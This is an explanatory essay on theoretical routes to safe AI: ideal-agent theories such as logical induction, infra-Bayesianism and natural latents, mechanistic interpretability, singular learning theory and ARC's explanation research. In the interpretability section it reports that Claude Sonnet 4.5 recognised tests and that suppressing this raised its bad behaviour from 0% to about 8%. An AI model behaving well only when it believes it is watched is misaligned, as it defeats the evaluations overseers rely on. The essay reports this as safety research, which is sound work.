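Davis also gives some of the best evidence against his own worry. Anthropic and others train models partly on an AI's judgement of which answers are better, and he notes that this can work better than using people's judgements. It is hard to see how the AI's judgements could help if its grasp of good behaviour were only a shallow illusion. He concludes that learned values can be reliable enough for products in daily use. That record is some evidence for learned values, and no understanding-based system has a comparable one. But it comes mostly from ordinary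 requests, so it is weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would behave in a situation with no precedent.

Human data may even correct some human faults. Davis imagines that a correct description of morality consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, and that each person gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, independently of everyone else. The average person would get 90 right, and about one in 38,000 would get all 100. If 11 people voted on each answer, the majority vote would be right on all 100 97% of the time. As with the pooled advisers, voting fails wherever most people make the same mistake.

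Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer in 2026 that models trained on human writing inherit roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by selling these models first, whereas an AI based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". An AI designed from a theory of intelligence would let its builders specify goals, but it wouldn't come with human values. The builders could use a language model as a source of information about what people want, and leave the planning to a system they understand. They would still have to check the language model, but checking a source of advice may be easier than checking a whole agent.

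The commenter who rejected Davis's hope also objects that guarantees may only ever place a trained system somewhere in a broad region of possible systems. Such a guarantee is still valuable if no system in the region would deceive its operators, even if nobody can predict the system's exact behaviour. But if the region contains every system with a low loss, the guarantee is nearly worthless, because that region would include the taxi networks.

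The most troubling objection is that a good theory would also speed up the development of more powerful AI. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* aims, among other things, to get better performance from the same computing power and data, and says that theory already helps developers decide how to spend their computing budgets. It also argues that governments can't easily regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A theory could plausibly both speed up development and make regulation easier, so the order of discoveries matters. If a theory of training arrives long before the rest, companies could build stronger systems more cheaply without being any better at limiting their behaviour or checking their goals.

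The table sets out what each grade of success could provide if it went well.

| Requirement | It fails if | Theory of training | Theory of what a system has learned | Design without copying people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict abilities before training | Published forecasts miss too often, or a simple curve does as well | Yes | No | Partly |
| Name the parts | Altering a randomly chosen part has effects nobody predicted | No | Yes | Yes, except for parts it learns |
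| Limit behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Someone finds an exception within the stated conditions | Averages only | Only if it covers enough of the system | Yes, where the limit is built in |
| Write and check goals | A second team can't find the goal, or behaviour doesn't follow a change | No | Checking only | Yes |
| Match performance at a bearable cost | A trained rival does better by more than the agreed gap | Helps | Adds the cost of analysis | Unknown |

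## Theories of ideal agents

One way to design an AI without copying people is to work out mathematically what an ideal agent would do, then build an approximation. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which weighs every program that might be producing its experiences and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI wouldn't be a plan for a real machine even if computers were vastly faster, because its definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, and a real machine is part of that world.

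### Agents inside their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters. Alexei, who resembles AIXI, plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, nothing in it can change him, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy, like any robot, lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one exact model of it. The world can damage or alter her, and she can alter herself.

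AIXI's guarantees assume that the true environment is one of those it considers. A program could compute each of these environments, or at least approximate it in a certain limited sense, but no program can do the same for AIXI. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI, and its guarantees don't apply there. Real computers have a similar problem, since two equally powerful machines can't each hold a complete model of the other and of everything else.

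An agent that can reason about itself faces an odder difficulty. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let *P* be the statement that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing. Demski and Garrabrant show that *P*, absurd as it looks, leads the agent to take the $5:

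1. If *P* has a proof, the agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
2. "The agent takes the $10" is then false. In logic, an if-statement with a false condition counts as true, so *P* is true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that *P* is true if *P* is provable.
4. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, whoever can prove that about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So *P* does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

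The agent goes wrong because it has no sound way to work out what would happen if it did something it can prove it won't do. Nobody has a general solution. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct repair, a version called joint AIXI that is part of its own environment, and reports both positive and negative results. Other researchers have instead picked one ability that AIXI is assumed to have and tried to define what it would mean for a limited agent to have it.

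### Logical induction

A real agent has to act without time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. For example, it may not have time to calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow it to be uncertain about this. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so consistent probabilities must make it at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes a reasoner that has already done every calculation, so it doesn't explain how one that hasn't should reason.

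*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written at MIRI, treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices every day. It trades with programs, called traders, that see the prices and place orders. Meanwhile a slower process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes proofs. A trader may run for longer each day, but its computing time on day *n* can't grow faster than some fixed power of *n*.

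The logical induction criterion is that no such trader can exploit the market. To define exploitation, write $T_i$ for a trader's order on day *i*, including the cash it spends or receives, and $D_n$ for the statements proved by day *n*. Then consider the set

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

Each $\mathbb{W}$ labels every statement true or false in a way that simple logic can't yet rule out, given $D_n$. The set therefore contains every value that the trader's holdings could still have on any day. A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never pass a fixed amount.

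Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader never risks more than about $50. After that, the trader makes 50 cents a day forever, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

Similar arguments show that the prices of a reasoner that passes must settle down, because a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. If no fast program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, or traders would profit from the difference. The reasoner must also give high probabilities to any series of theorems that a fast program can list, often long before anyone could prove them. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities.

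Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion for any process of publishing proofs. For any given trader, the program can find prices at which that trader makes no trades. It combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that the large trader makes no trades. Traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change, because otherwise such prices might not exist. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would trade at every price.

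They call the program "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no method for choosing what to reason about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, also calls the idea a partial solution. The criterion constrains only long-run behavior, so a reasoner could post absurd prices for the first billion days and still satisfy it.

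The builders of a successor based on logical induction would therefore have proofs about what it would eventually believe. These proofs would help them predict some of its abilities before running it, but they couldn't use the proofs to put a bound on its errors on any particular day, identify its parts or learn anything about its goals.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, has spent years on a different gap in AIXI. An agent smaller than its world can't expect any of its hypotheses to be exactly right, and a learner that assigns probabilities to wrong hypotheses can become confident in one of them. Infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alexander Appel, addresses this by letting a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. Her learning-theoretic agenda treats alignment as largely a problem of learning, in which an AI has to learn about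 the world and what its users want from partial information. Its builders should be able to prove how well it will do.

Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent assumes that the true distribution is in the set but does not assign probabilities to its members. It then picks the policy, or plan of action, with the highest worst-case expected value.

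A standard example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper on ambiguity is an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet on a colour pays $1 if the ball is that colour.

| Bet | Possible expected values | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
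| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An infra-Bayesian agent prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people have the same preferences, but no single probability for black can explain both, because the first requires black to be less probable than red and the second requires it to be more probable. The agent can also choose between black and yellow by tossing a fair coin. Black and yellow balls together make up 2/3 of the urn, so this plan wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix, the same as the bet on red. This is why the theory evaluates whole policies, including random ones.

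The agent needs a new rule for learning, because updating each distribution in the usual way can make it abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Suppose it wins if the ball is yellow, and must choose red or black as a second winning colour. At first it prefers black. Then it learns that the ball isn't yellow. After the usual update, red would have a worst-case probability of 1/3 and black of 0, so the agent would switch to red.

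The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by having the agent count what it would have won in the cases that didn't happen. The original probability of black, *b*, is between 0 and 2/3. The yellow cases contributed 2/3 − *b*, and the agent still adds that amount to the value of each bet. Red is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − *b* = 1 − *b*, or 1/3 at worst. Black is worth *b* + 2/3 − *b* = 2/3, so the agent stays with its plan.

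### Learning with a worst-case guarantee

A definition of good choices is of little use if no computer can learn to make them. Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* how well an agent of this kind could learn in a broad class of problems, but not that it could do so in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a narrower class in which it can, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

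Their problem is a game of *T* rounds. In each round, the learner picks an option *x*. A true but partial hypothesis $h^*$ limits the possible distributions of outcomes for that option, and an adversary chooses one of them. The learner sees the outcome *y* and receives a reward *r*. The best reward it could count on if it knew $h^*$ is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

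and its regret is how far its total falls short of $T V^*$ on average. In Kosoy and Pathak's version the options and the outcomes each form a ball in a space of several dimensions, and simple linear equations connect them.

The learner starts with too narrow a guess about which outcomes can occur. It plays the option that looks best under that guess, allowing for bad outcomes, until the average result strays too far from what it expected. It then widens the guess and chooses again. The learner finds out so much from each surprise that only a few can happen. Its regret, or total shortfall, over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and no learner can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million.

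Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In another variant, learning stays hard even if the learner has a tool that instantly finds the best option once the hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak, both of the research group CORAL, describe their work as a small step. The British research agency ARIA and Coefficient Giving funded the work. The researchers disclose that their own proof gave a regret of about $T^{2/3}$ and that GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds, this lowers the regret from roughly 10,000 to 1,000.

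Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they believe is the first working agent of this kind. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two levers, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In risky worlds, pulling the 70% lever could also make the agent lose 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assume a particular probability that its world was risky.

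When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%. An ordinary Bayesian agent that expected 99% of worlds to be risky did exactly as well, but one that expected 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that correctly expected 1%.

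Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. The agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and an open box that always contains $1. The closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability *α*, taking the closed box alone yields 10*α* dollars on average and taking both yields 11 − 10*α*, so taking only the closed box is better when *α* exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tested its decision-making rather than its ability to learn.

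Infra-Bayesianism comes closest to meeting the requirement for limits in unfamiliar situations. Builders could state how much reward they promise if one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true, and they would define the reward themselves. But regret is a total over many rounds, so the learner may do badly in some of them while it explores. Each round of these games also starts afresh, whereas the safety argument is mostly about irreversible mistakes. It is also unclear whether a hypothesis broad enough to be true of the real world would guarantee much reward.

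### Natural latents

Even if an agent made excellent predictions and had good guarantees, its builders might be unable to read its model of the world. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Does anything in Bob's network correspond to Alice's idea of the bias?

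Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which something must. Take two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent Λ is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what it observes. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: either $X_1$ or $X_2$ is enough to work out Λ.

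The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a good example. Measuring either half of the gas gives the same temperature, and given that temperature, the motion of the molecules in one half provides almost no further information about their motion in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

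If Alice's latent can be worked out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, it is information the two parts share. Under mediation, all shared information passes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's. The converse assumes that Bob's latent determines Alice's whichever mediating latent he uses. He could use $X_1$ itself or $X_2$ itself, since both satisfy mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

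Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem has a version with errors. If a latent Λ satisfies mediation to within $\epsilon_{med}$ bits, and each part of the world determines another latent Λ′ to within $\epsilon_{red}$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\,\epsilon_{red}$$

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known.

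Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, mostly from coins that are almost fair. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess.

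The theorem's limit depends on the number of flips. With one flip in each batch, the two flips agree only two-thirds of the time, and knowing the second leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the first. The limit is then 1.84 bits, which rules nothing out for a variable with two values, because its uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit. Many parts of the world have no natural latent, because nothing that connects them can be worked out from each one separately.

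The theorem shows only that Bob's latent must contain Alice's, which falls short of proving that all minds share concepts. His latent may contain much more, and the function that extracts hers could be too complicated to find. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, but the theorem doesn't require his to be natural. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' evidence that networks converge as a sign that concepts converge in practice, though networks agreed much less on details in the later comparisons with millions of pictures.

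They had published a version about a year earlier with a looser definition, in which the latent could contain some randomness. In the post that introduces *Natural Latents*, they call that version "mediocre" because its guarantees needed awkward qualifications. They have since proved that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. The Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the work.

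Natural latents would mainly help a successor's builders name the parts and write goals. If "the temperature of this room" is a natural latent, a goal stated in terms of it has a counterpart inside any system that predicts the room well and explains it in the way the theorem requires. Nobody has shown that "what this person wants" is a natural latent. The theorem also doesn't limit what a system does, because it covers only what the system represents.

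### Theory before engineering

After years of work, nobody has built a useful system on any of these theories. The closest is Aryal and colleagues' agent, whose task is to pull levers. Demski and Garrabrant agree that building a machine to pursue real goals is a hard engineering problem, but say that people must also find out "what it even means to build a learning agent like that". On this view, the lack of a product is to be expected while the basic definitions are missing. Wentworth and Lorell likewise claim only a first step and a mathematical foothold.

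Theory sometimes comes before a technology and sometimes after it. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, about a decade before engineers built one. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained in 1824 what limits their efficiency. AI has so far developed as the steam engine did, with practice ahead of theory, which makes it unlikely that a theory of ideal agents will come first. Supporters of a theory-first approach can answer that engineers learned from boilers that exploded, and that learning from failures is unsafe with a system whose failures might be permanent.

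If the reply about order could be repeated forever, it would protect the programme from any criticism. A fair test is whether approximating the programme's ideals comes to take less computation. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner is progress of that kind, but their hardness results show how quickly the progress could stop. Natural latents depend less on such progress, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to any predictor that meets its conditions, including a network that someone else has already trained.

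## Theories drawn from trained networks

Many researchers prefer to start with trained networks, which already work, and look for the theory inside them. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. In a 2023 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version, the machine instructions that a computer runs.

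The comparison assumes that a network has something like source code to recover. In *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Such work could explain what a network has learned, but not necessarily why training led to that solution instead of another. That question is about the learning rule, which other researchers study directly.

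### Addition on a circle

One of the most complete successes concerns addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, or one full circuit plus 37, so the answer is 37.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%, a kind of delayed success that researchers call grokking.

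By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number *a* into an angle,

$$\theta_a = \frac{360^\circ \times k}{113} \times a$$

where *k* is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The network then proceeds in four steps:

1. The first weights convert the two numbers *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of their angles.
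2. The middle of the network multiplies and combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle, using identities from school trigonometry such as $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the last weights compute $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$. This is 1 if *c* is at the total angle and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The network does all this for five values of *k* at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and gives the answer with the highest total.

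With *k* = 14, each step around the clock is about 44.6°. Not counting full turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, which is also the angle of 37, so 37 scores 1. This is the same kind of rotation as on the circle of weekdays.

The network needs several values of *k* because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, the wrong answer 45 is only 3.2° from the right answer, 37, and scores 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite 37 on the circle and scores −0.99. If all five values of *k* count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

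Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the last weights, which have 512 inputs, depend almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five values of *k*. Along each direction, the predicted wave accounted for 93–98% of the variation in the network's activity. Of the 512 neurons, 433 also fitted the explanation, each following a simple formula in only one of the five frequencies.

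In the strongest tests, the researchers removed parts of the network's output or its neurons' activity. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activity made the network do worse than random guessing. The explanation therefore covers nearly everything that affects the network's answers, though some neurons don't fit it neatly.

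The explanation also let researchers follow the mechanism during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the sums. Over the next 8,000, the rotations gradually took over, although accuracy on new sums stayed low. The network then discarded what it had memorised, and its accuracy on new sums jumped. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, and the rotations needed smaller weights overall than the memorised answers. Networks trained without any such pressure never showed this jump in accuracy.

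This is mainly a theory of what the network learned, and it only partly explains how the network learned it. Nanda and colleagues couldn't have predicted when the jump would come, and analyzing a single task took them a great deal of manual work. Knowing the task isn't enough to predict the mechanism either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up studies in which networks trained with different settings learned to add in qualitatively different ways.

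### What these methods reveal about frontier models

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was working on narrower problems where it could measure success, as he explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team's post *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes near-complete reverse-engineering as still "far out of reach".

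His main example came from Anthropic, which found no bad behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the model had become much better at detecting when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing a real user, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the model ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The method required no detailed knowledge of how the model works.

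More elaborate tools have had mixed results. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item will correspond to a concept people recognise. The team found these tools good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much worse than simpler methods at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind. The team had also expected detectors built on the readable items to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't.

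Critics had expected this. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that wanting to trace a model's reasoning through its parts is understandable, but that more than a decade of research counts against it. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda himself thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". One commenter on the team's post regretted that so many safety researchers no longer even aim for a fundamental understanding of intelligence. Another replied that most progress of any kind comes from modest improvements.

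Work on Claude's J-space in 2026 revealed something about how a very large network is organised, but it covers only one aspect of the model. Researchers have a growing collection of facts about what frontier systems have learned, some of them useful, but nothing close to a complete account of these systems.

### Turning networks into code

A more radical proposal is to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program, and prove that the program is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the only way to guarantee control of powerful AI is to build it so that it provably meets written requirements. They expect advances in interpretability and automated theorem proving to make this routine. They also allow for networks that nobody can read, but such a network would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe.

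This relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it. The weak point is the description of the world that the proof assumes. A proof that a program never sends a certain command is about the program alone, but a proof that no one will be hurt also depends on a formal account of people and machines, and the guarantee fails wherever that account is wrong.

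In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the extraction step for small problems. Their system, MIPS, trains recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running state. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights without changing its behaviour. Next, it checks whether the running states fall into clusters that could represent bits or whole numbers. If they do, MIPS reduces the network's behaviour to a table, searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, and writes that formula as Python code.

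For a network that adds binary numbers, the running states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The program that MIPS produced takes two input digits and the incoming carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. This is the addition method children learn, in base two. The researchers then had to work by hand, using a verification tool called Dafny, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than those in the tests.

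MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs and three tries at writing a program. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark included only tasks that the researchers' small networks could learn perfectly. MIPS failed when the clusters were too noisy or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as it did when tracking which number had occurred most often.

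MIPS can produce a program that gives the right answers but is hard to understand. One network learned to output the sum of the last five numbers. When the researchers skipped the step that simplifies the weights, MIPS produced a correct program whose variables started at values like 198, −11 and 483 and mixed together in strange ways. With that step, it produced an equally correct but readable program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

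Michaud and colleagues left transformers and much larger networks for future work. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) work on a related problem in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, using methods with provable guarantees instead of rules of thumb. Extracting a program from a network, when it succeeds, fully explains what the network learned, but not the learning rule. A program extracted from a frontier model would also probably be enormous.

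### Singular learning theory

Both the memorised sums and the rotations fitted the training data in the addition experiment, but the network ended up with the rotations. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a general account of such choices. It concerns an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and gives more probability to settings that fit the data. The cost of a solution is roughly

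$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the loss per example and *λ* measures the solution's complexity. The learner prefers the solution with the lowest cost.

Suppose that one solution has *λ* = 1 and another has *λ* = 10, and that the simpler one's loss is worse by 0.05 per example. With natural logarithms:

| Training examples | Extra cost of the simpler solution's errors | Extra cost of the other's complexity | Preferred |
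|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 62.2 | Simpler |
| 2,000 | 100 | 68.4 | More complex |

The preference changes at about 1,290 examples. The penalty for errors grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. A learner that gets more data can therefore switch quite suddenly from a crude rule to a more accurate one.

Complexity here depends on how far the weights can move before the loss rises, not on how many weights there are. Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, and its loss is $(u+v)^2$. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the settings with a loss below a small limit *ε* form a long strip. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$, both weights have to stay close to zero, and these settings form a disc. Reducing *ε* to a hundredth of its value shrinks the strip's area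 to a tenth and the disc's to a hundredth. In general, the volume of settings with a loss below *ε* shrinks as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, so *λ* is ½ for the strip and 1 for the disc.

A solution with a low *λ* fills more of the space of possible weights, so the ideal learner favours it. *Patterning* (2026) describes *λ* as determining which of several algorithms with the same loss the learner favours. That is probably its most important role in large models, because with trillions of tokens even a slight difference in loss outweighs a large difference in complexity.

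The theory has mostly helped researchers recognise changes in real networks rather than forecast them. Ji, Wang and Sun review the evidence in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). In small transformers, estimates of *λ* change as the network moves between stages of learning, and a refined version distinguishes parts of the network that have different functions. Researchers have applied related methods to models with up to nine billion weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a choice between solutions of the kind in the table, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects *λ* to how far a network can be compressed.

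Ji and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved versions from different points in its training. They identified the parts the model uses to match nested brackets and tested whether the parts that became more important to the task were also the ones whose weights became more tightly constrained. To some extent they were, with a correlation of 0.51 between changes in importance and changes in the steepness of the loss, where 1 is perfect agreement. But much of the correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, so it is weaker evidence about individual parts than 0.51 would suggest.

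The test also exposed a problem with the usual way of estimating *λ*, which changes the weights at random and records how much the loss rises. In Pythia-1B, this method changed each weight by several times its own size, so the altered model no longer made the same predictions. When the researchers kept the weights closer to their original values, the estimate contained almost no information about the model.

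Ji and colleagues point out that singular learning theory can't identify which computation a change in *λ* reflects. It also describes an ideal learner, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights and may never reach the optimal solution.

### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a broader case, based on gradient descent itself. Its evidence includes simplified networks whose training people can solve exactly. Imagine a network with two weights in a row, so that it multiplies its input by $u = w_1 w_2$, and suppose the correct multiplier is *s*. If the weights start out small and equal, training on the squared error changes *u* at the rate

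$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

in suitable units of time. Progress is slow while *u* is tiny, then fast, then slow again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from 0.001, the network is halfway to its target after about 1.0 units of time if *s* is 4, and after about 3.5 if *s* is 1. Larger networks of this type, called deep linear networks, behave similarly when they start with small weights. They pick up the strongest patterns in the data first, in a series of fairly sudden steps.

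A second source of evidence is limiting cases, such as networks of infinite width, where the mathematics is simpler. A third is empirical laws, such as the smooth curves that relate loss to scale. Theorists have also learned how some training settings should change with a network's size, so developers can tune them on a small model and transfer them to a large one. Finally, different networks often behave alike, which suggests common causes.

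The paper compares its proposed theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. According to the paper, the theory should begin from the basic facts of training, make numerical predictions, and state where it stops applying. It would explain the learning rule, but only broad features of what networks learn. However, exact solutions exist mostly for networks much simpler than the ones people use, and the promising results do not yet form a single theory.

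### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for explanations of what networks have learned, though people may never be able to read these explanations. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as combining interpretability with formal verification. *Competing with sampling*, also from ARC, says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use the explanation to calculate how the network will behave.

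For example, suppose an artificial neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone could estimate its average output by trying 10,000 random inputs, with a typical error of about 0.006. Or they could calculate the average from the neuron's definition, without sampling, as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399.

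ARC's matching sampling principle, as the talk *Low probability estimation* explains it, is the conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. This matters most for failures too rare to show up in tests, which a calculation from the structure might still reveal.

In May 2026 ARC reported progress in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP is a plain network of layered neurons, and the ones in this study had random weights. Very deep networks and narrow ones remain open problems even when the weights are random. Trained networks are harder still because training has given them structure that the method has to find, and ARC expects this to require a record of the training process.

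ARC has also published a set of tiny trained networks for others to explain. The largest that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*. They tried and failed to fully understand one with 432, according to the announcement as read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The addition network had more than 200,000 weights, but ARC's standard is stricter because its explanations must give accurate estimates of how well a network performs.

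In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who now leads ARC, sets out a plan to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict where that behaviour will fail, and then train against the predicted failures. The plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one when they looked hard enough. The plan also assumes that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, so that a search like gradient descent could do it. He gives this less than even odds.

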